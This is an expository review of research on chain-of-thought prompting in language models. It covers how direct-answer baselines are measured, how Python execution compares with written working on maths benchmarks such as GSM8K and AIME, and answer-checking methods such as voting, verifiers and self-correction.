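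The test shows that trouble with execution is enough to make direct answers fail, even once the set-up is done. It doesn't show that the models could have done the set-up without writing anything, because the program is a form of written working. Wei and colleagues had instead explained their equation-only result by the difficulty of the set-up, arguing that GSM8K questions were too hard to translate into an equation without some reasoning in words first. Both explanations may be right for the models tested, since many of LaMDA's errors in 2022 were errors of understanding. By 2024, models were much better at setting up grade-school problems, which left execution as the main obstacle.

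Writing out the steps makes long calculations easier but does not make them reliable. Most GSM8K-Hard problems need the same operations as the GSM8K problems they are based on, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy with chain-of-thought was 94.2% on GSM8K and 52.2% on GSM8K-Hard.

### When a direct answer isn't direct

All of these comparisons assume that a direct answer contains no reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is often false. Of the 20 published comparisons it examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning, which many models do without being asked.

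They compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the **requested baseline**, they asked the model to give only its final answer, without working, and did not restrict its reply. For the **forced baseline**, they made the same request but also began the reply with the opening of the answer box. They then stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but not for much reasoning.

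One question in MATH-500 concerns a boy who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply by instead. When asked for only the answer, a model from the Qwen family wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of reciprocals, and correctly answered 3/2. When forced to answer immediately, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because the question asked only for the multiplier. The first response would normally count as a direct answer because of its prompt, but it included working that helped the model answer correctly.

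Ariel and colleagues ran 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on every question under both baselines and with chain-of-thought, averaging over 24 versions of each prompt. They counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Long answers were more common on harder questions. Even when the prompt told models not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of their answers were long.

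Some long answers only restate the question and contain no reasoning. A language model read a sample of them and found at least one real step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Roughly a quarter to a third of the supposedly direct answers to mathematics questions therefore included some working. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, their accuracy was 38.0%, closer to the 46.9% they reached with chain-of-thought than to the 17.7% they reached when forced to answer at once.

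The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship commercial model, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline but by only 2.7 points over the requested baseline. When asked for just an answer, the model wrote long replies 79% of the time, so the requested baseline already included most of the benefit of reasoning.

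Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction, which assumes that long requested answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers. The gain over the requested baseline is then the full gain multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max, that share is 21% and the full gain is 16.0 points, which gives 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they observed. The correction needs only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key. It worked well on MATH-500 and less well on GSM8K, and it failed on HotpotQA, a test about Wikipedia passages, where long answers are often just long names.

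### Which models gain most

Some models constantly reason even when asked not to, while others never do. A baseline that only asks for direct answers therefore understates the gain from chain-of-thought for some models but not others, so the choice of baseline can change which model seems to benefit more. Two large models on GSM8K are an example.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
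| Share of requested answers that were long | 41% | under 1% |
| Requested answer | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Forced answer | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Gain over requested answer | 38.8 points | 40.4 points |
| Gain over forced answer | 60.6 points | 40.6 points |

When Llama and Mistral are asked to give only an answer, their scores look almost identical, and Mistral seems to gain slightly more from writing out its steps. When they are forced to answer immediately, Llama scores 22 points lower than Mistral, and its gain from writing out its steps is much larger. Llama had made up the difference by reasoning in replies that were supposed to contain only an answer.

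Across all pairs of the 29 models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Some of these reversals were between models with almost equal gains, where a small change is enough. But the order also reversed in 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Rewording the one sentence that asks for the answer reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced one.

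This puts several well-known claims in a different light:

- **Larger models gain more.** Kojima and colleagues reported this in 2022. Ariel and colleagues checked eight series of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven of them under the requested baseline and in four under the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic tasks, the numbers were six and eight.
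- **Chain-of-thought hurts small models.** This was one of Wei and colleagues' findings. The smallest model in a series now rarely loses accuracy, whichever baseline is in use.
- **The best models need it least.** On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy on forced answers went with about one more point of gain. With requested answers, the same relationship was almost flat, at 0.03 points. Better models appeared to benefit no more than weaker ones, largely because they had already used some of the benefit.
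- **Chain-of-thought helps symbolic tasks more than language tasks.** Sprague and colleagues' main finding survived. Symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained 14.5 points more than language tasks with requested answers and 18.2 more with forced ones.

Direct answers that contain reasoning are less of a problem in Sprague and colleagues' own experiments than in most. They checked where the answer began in each reply, and on GSM8K their direct answers started an average of 22 to 37 characters in, which leaves little room for reasoning. Their survey of 110 papers lacks this safeguard, and hidden reasoning in direct answers may be one reason why the average gain from chain-of-thought on mathematics was 12.3 points in the survey and 27.6 in their own tests. The models and datasets also differed.

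The 2022 results probably hold up for similar reasons. Kojima and colleagues began the model's reply with an answer cue and took the first number as its answer, much as a forced baseline does. Wei and colleagues used examples that showed only answers. When Ariel and colleagues placed five such examples before GSM8K questions, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

That result also shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a method's apparent effect. The five examples lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points on average when measured with requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points when measured with forced answers. The examples helped models answer at once, but also stopped them from reasoning when they otherwise would have.

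The forced baseline has its own problems, because starting a model's reply can change its behavior in ways unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B wrote long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 requests, yet it scored 50.7% when Ariel and colleagues began its reply and 36.2% when they only asked for the answer. The panel's models also had at most 35 billion parameters, though six larger models showed similar disagreements.

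The right baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a working product should compare it with the product's current replies, even if some of those already show working. The theory is about what written working adds beyond a few forward passes, and a baseline that forces the model to answer directly tests this more closely.

### From prompting to training

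Reasoning models already think step by step without being prompted to. Ariel and colleagues list several tests of how such prompts affect them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. Khan (2025) found that a more tightly specified chain-of-thought prompt helped GPT-4o but did worse than the plain version on GPT-5. Worked examples, which had helped PaLM so much, consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, according to its developers.

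None of these comparisons included a baseline that forced the model to answer directly, so they show that the extra instruction adds little, but not how much reasoning itself adds. Preet and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately and found that prompting techniques brought only small gains, while switching on a model's built-in reasoning added between 2.1 and 12.7 points, depending on the model. Such comparisons may become harder, because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

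On easy problems, built-in reasoning isn't necessarily better than a prompt. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, seven of them from the Qwen family.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Requested answer | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Prompted chain-of-thought | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Built-in reasoning | 84.6% | 85.5% |

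Built-in reasoning did worse mainly because some models wrote so much that they hit the 30,720-token limit before answering. This happened in 11.4% of GSM8K replies and 12.8% of MATH-500 replies. Models that rarely hit the limit did about as well with built-in reasoning as with the prompt on GSM8K, and better on MATH-500. A few hundred tokens of ordinary working are usually enough for a grade-school word problem.

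Longer reasoning helps on harder problems, such as those of the AIME competition. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, keeps a leaderboard called *AIME* that covers the sixty questions of the 2024 and 2025 exams. Each model answered every question eight times, and its score is its average accuracy across those attempts. Every model was told to reason step by step, so the following table shows what built-in reasoning adds to a chain-of-thought prompt. The token counts are per question.

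| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3% | 44.6% | 1,660 | 26,500 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27.1% | 91.9% | 1,830 | 8,430 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 51.5% | 17,530 | 16,900 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 84.6% | 3,420 | 11,420 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 1,310 | 17,740 |

Most of the gains from reasoning are large, about 19 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 65 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Three of the five models used five to sixteen times as many tokens with reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. It wrote about as much with reasoning off as with it on, and its scores were almost the same, which fits Ariel and colleagues' argument.

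Length only partly explains the scores, however, since a later model can score higher with short solutions than an earlier one did with long ones. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.5 used 1,310 tokens per question and scored 76.9%, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used about 11,000 and scored 71.5%.

### How the AIME filled up

In the Vals AI results, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored between 12% and 14%, depending on the version, and o1 scored 71.5%. GPT-5 reached 93.4% in 2025. In the last update, on April 16, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark at 96.88%. The median score among high-school students who qualified through an earlier round has historically been four to six correct answers out of fifteen, or roughly 27% to 40%.

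Vals AI describes its prompt and how it extracted answers, but mentions no code interpreter or other tool, so the scores appear to measure written working alone. The company has since stopped running it on new models because the test is saturated.

The leading score corresponds to 471 correct answers in 480 attempts. The nine errors could come from missing one question in all eight runs and another question once. On Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, a separate leaderboard for the thirty questions from 2025, GPT-5.2 leads with 99.0% and GPT-5 Codex has 98.7%, a difference of about a tenth of one question.

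Some of the rise may come from memorisation, since the questions and answers for the 2024 and 2025 exams were online before the top models came out. Vals AI notes that scores can differ substantially between the two exams. But memorisation does not as easily explain the difference between the two modes of the same model, because a model that had memorised an answer would not need another 16,000 tokens to produce it.

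Because AIME scores are already close to the maximum, the benchmark is also of limited use for evaluating other methods. Code execution could add less than two points to the best score achieved without tools, so testing whether it helps requires harder problems, heavier arithmetic or weaker models.

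## Code execution compared with written working

In November 2022, two research groups proposed having a language model write a program instead of working through the steps in text. Luyu Gao and colleagues called their method program-aided language models (PAL), and Wenhu Chen and colleagues called theirs program-of-thoughts prompting. Both methods prompt the model to write its whole solution in Python, so the model sets up the problem and an interpreter runs the code.

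*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) puts the early gains from code execution at up to 13.5% on grade-school word problems. That advantage has since disappeared on easy questions. In Sprague and colleagues' GSM8K test, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with ordinary chain-of-thought than with programs run in Python, so the useful comparisons now come from longer calculations and harder problems.

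The 2022 methods also allowed only one program per question, as Hwang and colleagues point out, so the model could not use the output to try another approach. Most later systems use tool-integrated reasoning, which removes that limit.

### Writing a program and running it

Using Python changes both the form of a solution and the machine that carries it out. Tong and colleagues separated the two effects. In one condition, they instructed the model to reason in words and forbade code. In another, they instructed it to write a Python program and then work out in words what the program would print. For a third score, they ran the program from the second reply. The last two scores rest on identical programs, so any difference between them comes from execution alone.

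Six models each attempted 1,113 problems three times. The problems covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, string matching, shortest paths and scheduling.

| Model | Reasoning in words | Program traced in words | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Codestral 2508 | 15.0% | 15.8% | 52.7% |
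| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| All six | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |

Writing code without running it made almost no difference, with an average gain of 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the same code added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71).

The paired scores also show how badly the models traced their own code. When a program was correct, a model tracing it in words got the right answer only about a third of the time. Tracing succeeded where Python failed in 1.6% of all cases. Llama 3.1 70B had lost no accuracy by tracing its GSM8K programs, but those take only a few steps. Tong and colleagues' tasks often take many more, and their models fell further behind Python on larger problems, as the formula for compounding errors would predict.

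The gain also varied a great deal with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Problems | Reasoning in words | Program traced in words | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hard problems | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Algorithms that take quadratic time | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Algorithms that take linear time | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
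| Ten other tasks, including sorting | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row contains puzzles such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, where a solver may have to rule out a huge number of combinations. These puzzles account for more than half of the overall gain from Python, and arithmetic accounts for about a fifth. The headline figure of 31 points therefore mainly measures what an interpreter adds to long searches and procedures.

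The zeros in the last row are odd, because sorting a list takes one line of Python. Failing every task with every method suggests a mismatch between the expected and actual output formats more than a lack of ability. Without these ten tasks, the three overall scores would rise to about 19%, 19% and 54%, but the conclusion would be the same.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether code leaves out something that a written explanation contains. They had a model translate its programs into prose, then added the prose to the question and asked for an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its own original reasoning. They found no significant difference between the translations and the original reasoning, but in follow-up tests with Haiku the translations always scored lower, by 4.5 to 13 points depending on how many examples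 the translation prompt included. A program seems to contain most of what the written reasoning does, though perhaps not all.

All six models were small or dated by 2026, and none was a leading reasoning model. The experiment clearly explains why Python helped them, but the size of the gain may differ for stronger models.

### Competition problems

Access to Python mattered a lot for one small model in competition mathematics, even though a solver usually has to find an approach before there is anything to compute. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with and without an interpreter. The model, made by Alibaba, specialises in mathematics but does not write the long working of a reasoning model. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and OlymMATH contains olympiad problems.

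| Test | Written working | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 45.2% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| OlymMATH | 3.4% | 18.4% |

Using Python raised the model's score by about 4 points on MATH-500 and by between 14 and 18 points on the harder tests. The model solved five times as many olympiad problems with Python as without it, but still fewer than 20% of them.

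Hwang and colleagues found no benefit from prompting two small reasoning models to use Python. Across five sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 65.0% with written working and 62.6% with Python, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 32.2% and 29.8%. Both drops are within the margin of error. The models had learned to solve problems in long prose with a lot of rechecking, and probably had little practice using an interpreter.

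Training changed this. Hwang and colleagues' method, THINC (short for "thinking in code"), begins with 12,200 sample solutions, each consisting of a short plan in words followed only by code. Learning this format at first lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 48.1%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.1%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a model almost sixty times as large, averaged 75.2% without Python. The difference is also within the margin of error, so the small model trained to use Python roughly matched the much larger one working without it.

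Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems to use Python and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Their hardest test used the 512 most difficult problems in Omni-MATH that a program could grade. The table lists the text-only score first and the score with Python second.

| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH (hardest 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 51.8% → 68.4% | 35.9% → 51.3% |
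| 8 | 80.5% → 88.3% | 72.6% → 87.9% | 51.5% → 68.7% |
| 256 | 90.0% → 96.7% | 86.7% → 96.7% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, one attempt with Python solved about as many problems as eight attempts without it. After 256 attempts, the model with Python had solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and had failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. On each year's AIME, the final gap was two or three questions. Pass@256 measures only potential, because a user with 256 different answers would still have to pick the right one.

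The gain extended beyond problems that a standard algorithm solves. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a direct application of a textbook algorithm). Python helped most on the highest-rated problems, but it also raised pass@256 by about 9 points on those rated 2.5 or lower.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b are different, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b with every corner on the circle. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon. The model first reduced the geometry to one equation in a single unknown x between 0 and 1:

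```
m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π
```

It could not solve this equation exactly, so it wrote a program that searched for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and printed the correct answer, 940. Writing out 10,000 such checks would be impractical, but a shorter method exists. A pair has a solution if m + n is at most 12 and one of the numbers is at least 7, which gives 30 pairs, or if m + n is at least 13 and one of them is at most 5, which gives 910. As with the theorem about token budgets, Python made one method feasible, so the model did not have to find a cleverer one.

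The baseline in Lin and Xu's pass@k comparison is unclear. They trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B on the same problems and with the same algorithm as the model with Python, and they plot the progress of both. In the pass@k comparison, however, they label the Python model "RL trained" and the other "Qwen3 8B". If that baseline was the original model, part of the gain comes from extra training and not from Python.

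Bai and colleagues' pass@k experiment avoids this difficulty by testing an untrained model with and without Python. On two years of the AIME and two levels of OlymMATH, that model solved more problems with Python, and with enough attempts it even overtook the version trained to use Python. So the interpreter itself lets a model solve more problems, and training mostly makes the model more likely to solve them on the first try. The trained model did much worse without the interpreter.

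### Scores that developers publish

The cleanest comparison for a commercial model would be one model on one test, with and without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives GPT-5's accuracy on AIME 2025 without tools as 94.6%. A leaderboard page, Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, lists the same figure beside 99.6% for GPT-5 with Python. The five-point difference equals one and a half questions. Python also removes more than nine-tenths of the remaining errors, which makes it sound far more important. Both descriptions are accurate, but the test is too easy for GPT-5 to show which is more useful.

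OpenAI warns against directly comparing AIME scores obtained with tools and those obtained without them. One reason is that an interpreter can turn a problem into a different task. Hwang and colleagues show this with a question from AIME 2026, which asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. A program can try every pair in a few lines. Without a program, a solver has to find the insight the exam is meant to test, that a + b + ab + 1 = (a + 1)(b + 1). The number plus one must therefore be a product of two different factors, each at least 2. Of the 100 candidates from 2 to 101, 26 are primes and four (4, 9, 25 and 49) are squares of primes, which leaves 70.

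Models also look more alike when they can use tools. In OpenAI's chart for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the AIME 2025 scores with tools are 98.7% for gpt-oss-20b, 97.9% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b, 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini. These scores are within half a question of one another. Hwang and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 69.8% on the same exam without tools. The 29-point difference shouldn't be credited to Python alone, because they ran the model at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the two evaluations may differ in other ways.

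Since the AIME is saturated, a fair test of the leading 2026 models needs different problems. Tong and colleagues tested two of these models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 350 of their own algorithmic problems.

| Model | Reasoning in words | Program traced in words | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 fits the earlier pattern, but its gain from Python is smaller, at 11 points. The Opus scores are hard to interpret because each percentage covers a different number of replies, apparently those from which a program could extract an answer. There were 330 such replies for reasoning in words but only 138 for running code. If every missing reply counted as wrong, Opus would score 49.7% in words and 30.6% with Python. The same adjustment would reduce GPT-5.4's gain to about 7 points. Python probably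 still helps strong models on long procedures, but this test can't show how much.

### Fewer tokens for a similar score

Even where Python adds little accuracy, it can shorten the solution. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied how reasoning models use the Python interpreter inefficiently. Adding a sentence that suggested Python to the start of the model's reasoning raised the share of problems on which it used code from 50% to 90%. The models still tended to do a long calculation by hand before using code, and then to check Python's result by hand.

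Li and colleagues corrected both habits by editing the model's own solutions. When it began a tedious calculation, they inserted a remark that Python would be easier and opened a code block. When it began to recheck Python's arithmetic, they inserted a remark that this was unnecessary. They edited 30 solutions this way and trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on them. They then had it solve 820 more problems, kept the solutions that were correct and free of both habits, and trained it on those too.

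| Model | Uses Python | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, before training | no | 77.5% |
| The same, after training on edited solutions | yes | 81.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | no | 48.1% |
| The same, after training on edited solutions and reinforcement learning | yes | 56.4% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | no | 56.3% |

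The larger model used about 30% fewer tokens than its text-only counterpart on AIME problems and gained about 4 points in accuracy. The smaller one used about 50% fewer tokens and gained about 8 points. However, DeepScaleR (last row) reached the same average as the smaller model without any tool, so at that size training seems to explain most of the improvement in accuracy, while Python explains the shorter solutions.

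Li and colleagues also compared their larger model with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that works entirely in text. On AIME 2024, their model used about 7,000 tokens per question and QwQ-32B used about 14,000. They describe the two models' performance as the same, though QwQ-32B scored slightly higher, at 79.5% against 76.7%.

Bai and colleagues found a much larger reduction in tokens, along with a clearer loss of accuracy. Their model with Python averaged 1,726 tokens and 34.4% accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH. A text-only reasoning model of similar size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 44.7% but used about eight times as many tokens (13,831). The Python model typically sketched a plan, ran one or two programs and stopped, whereas the reasoning model tried several approaches and rechecked its work.

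Solutions that use Python can still be long. Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 13,500 tokens per problem, most of them code. An interpreter saves the tokens a model would otherwise use for arithmetic, but the model can use just as many exploring and checking in code.

### Where the gains stop

Bai and colleagues sorted the problems of AIME 2024 and OlymMATH into four subjects and compared accuracy with and without Python. Algebra, number theory and combinatorics improved substantially with Python, but geometry barely improved, and reinforcement learning with the tool did little to change that. They explain that a geometry problem depends on building the right picture, and exact arithmetic doesn't help if the picture is wrong.

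Python can do more with a geometry problem once a model has turned the picture into numbers. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, triangle ABC has circumcentre O, M is the midpoint of BC, and the known distances are AO = 53, OM = 28 and AM = 75. The model did the hard part, which was setting up the coordinates. It placed M at the origin, which puts B and C 45 units to either side because 53² − 28² = 45², and left the vector calculations to Python.

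Running the code also fails to catch set-up errors in other subjects. Of the failed programs that Tong and colleagues examined, 70% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, 9% had a syntax error, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. An interpreter reports only the last three kinds of failure.

Bai and colleagues found something similar on the AIME. All the code ran without an error in 36% of 615 wrong replies from their trained model. They suggest that code that runs may be more likely to mislead a model than code that crashes, since the model accepts the result and stops. But in their data, about 49% of replies in which all the code ran were correct, compared with about 26% of those in which some code failed, so code that runs is a modest sign that the answer is right.

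A crash is at least a sign that something is wrong, and some models can often recover from it. Hwang and colleagues measured how often a model still solved the problem after its first few code blocks had all failed. Their own model did so in 64% to 69% of cases after one to three consecutive failures, and in 33% after five. For ASTER-4B, which mixes prose and code throughout, the share fell from 52% after one failure to 19% after five. Cases with five consecutive failures are probably rare and involve harder problems, so the later figures are less certain.

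Reasoning for longer before writing a program can reduce errors in setting up some problems. When models were about to stop reasoning, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues inserted a word such as "wait", which made them continue before writing their final code. This improved accuracy on mathematics, ordering and optimisation tasks, but results were mixed on spatial, logical and search problems.

**Arithmetic in prose** is another weak point, because Python protects only the calculations the model runs in it. The faulty line `arrived = 1030896` in the pens example came from arithmetic done in prose. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this failure but do not count how often it happens. They do measure how often the final answer appeared somewhere in the interpreter's output. It did so 99.2% of the time for their model, compared with 88.4% and 74.3% for two other models trained to use Python, ReTool-32B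 and rStar2-Agent-14B. These figures set only a loose bound on the problem, because a program that starts from a wrong constant also prints its answer.

Their own method also leaves constants in the code. Under the prompt that produced their training examples, every code block ran in a fresh process, so the model had to copy earlier results into each new program. Python computed those results, so they are far more likely to be right than mental arithmetic, but the model can still miscopy them.

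Duplicated work also limits the gain. A model may describe an algorithm step by step in prose and then write a program that repeats the description, or it may finish the solution in words and run code only to confirm it. In Li and colleagues' first version, which had the opening hint but none of the later corrections, most of the code checked results the model had already worked out. They give the share as 68.2% in one place and 82.4% in another. After training on the edited solutions, the share was about half.

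Duplication clearly uses more tokens, but there is less evidence that it reduces accuracy. THINC, which confines prose to the opening plan, averaged about four points more than ASTER-4B, a model with the same starting point and a similar training process, but the confidence intervals overlap. THINC also repeats work in code. On the AIME 2026 question about a + b + ab, its first program printed the correct answer, 70, and the model then ran four more programs to check it.

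Lin and Xu tested the effect of using code earlier in a solution. Their trained model typically made its first call to Python after about 4,000 tokens, when most of the reasoning was done. When they adjusted the training to favour correct solutions that used code earlier, the first call came after about 1,000 tokens. The number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

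## Checking and repeating answers

Most wrong programs run without an error, so an interpreter rarely gives a model a reason to try again. A model can also solve a problem many times and compare the answers. A second model can learn to tell good solutions from bad ones, the same model can review its own answer, or a program can test it. All of these methods use more tokens than a single solution, and extra solutions raise accuracy by themselves. A fair test of any check therefore compares it with a vote over as many solutions as the model could generate with the same number of tokens.

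### Voting over many solutions

In self-consistency, the model solves the same problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the solutions differ, and a program returns the most common final answer without needing a judge. The method relies on correct solutions arriving at the same number, since mistakes tend to vary from one solution to the next.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using 40 solutions per problem. They compared it with a single chain of thought in which the model always took its most likely next token. The table gives the accuracy of both on GSM8K.

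| Model | One solution | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The two strongest models gained about 18 points without any further training, but they had to generate 40 solutions per question instead of one. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution. PaLM then scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because it assigned nearly all its solutions about the same probability.

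Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. Suppose a model misreads "a quarter of the pens" as whole boxes in 55% of its solutions to the pens problem and solves it correctly in the rest. A single solution is correct 45% of the time, but a vote over five solutions is correct 41% of the time, and a vote over 41 solutions only about a quarter of the time. Set-up errors are more likely to cause this failure than calculation slips, because slips produce many different wrong numbers while a misreading leads to the same one each time.

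*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested, though average accuracy can hide this. On one set of problems, voting over 64 solutions raised a Llama model's accuracy from 25.2% to 30.5%, while a Qwen model did very slightly worse than with a single solution.

### A second model that ranks solutions

An older method trains a second model, called a verifier, to score solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it along with the GSM8K dataset in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each one. They marked each solution by whether its final answer was correct, then trained the verifier to predict that mark from the problem and the solution. For a test question, the first model writes 100 solutions, and the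 solution the verifier scores highest is used as the answer.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. According to figures that Wang and colleagues collected, a verifier raised the larger model's accuracy from 35% to 55%. Both models could call a calculator, so the verifier probably did more than catch arithmetic errors.

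The verifier also made mistakes. Accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter model wrote more solutions per question, up to 400, and then fell. With more solutions, some wrong solution is more likely to get the verifier's top score. Taking a vote among several highly ranked solutions reduced this problem. With 100 solutions, accuracy was highest when the vote included only the top three to five, which suggests that the ranking made the vote more accurate. A large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues and did not check the solutions thoroughly.

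A verifier can also save tokens by signalling when to stop generating solutions. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained verifier scores two solutions, and more are generated only if it rates both as wrong. This method was more accurate than voting when few attempts were allowed. With more attempts, the two were about equally accurate, but the verifier method used as little as a third of the tokens. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B reached 77% with the verifier, using three-quarters of the tokens that voting used.

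### Asking a model to review its answer

Training a verifier takes many marked solutions, which would not be needed if a model could check its own work. In the usual procedure, the model answers, reviews its answer, and then answers again using the review. Early results were encouraging, with a gain of about 7 points on GSM8K in one case.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced gains from self-correction to the stopping rule. Earlier experiments had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was correct, so the model could fix mistakes without risking changing a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key.

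| Model, on GSM8K | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the answer key, every model did worse after reviewing its answers. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Other wordings of the request changed how much accuracy fell, but none improved it. The GPT-3.5 row covers all 1,319 test questions, while the other rows cover only 200, so the smaller differences in those rows could be due to chance.

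An invented example shows how a review can lower accuracy even when it catches most mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A checker flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers (60%) and 7 of the 70 right ones (10%). The model tries the flagged questions again and correctly answers 40% of those it first got wrong and 70% of those it first got right. In the second column below, only the share of right answers that the checker flags is different.

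| | Flags 10% of right answers | Flags 40% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers left alone | 63 | 42 |
| Right answers flagged, then right again | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers flagged, then right | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| **Final accuracy** | **75.1%** | **68.8%** |

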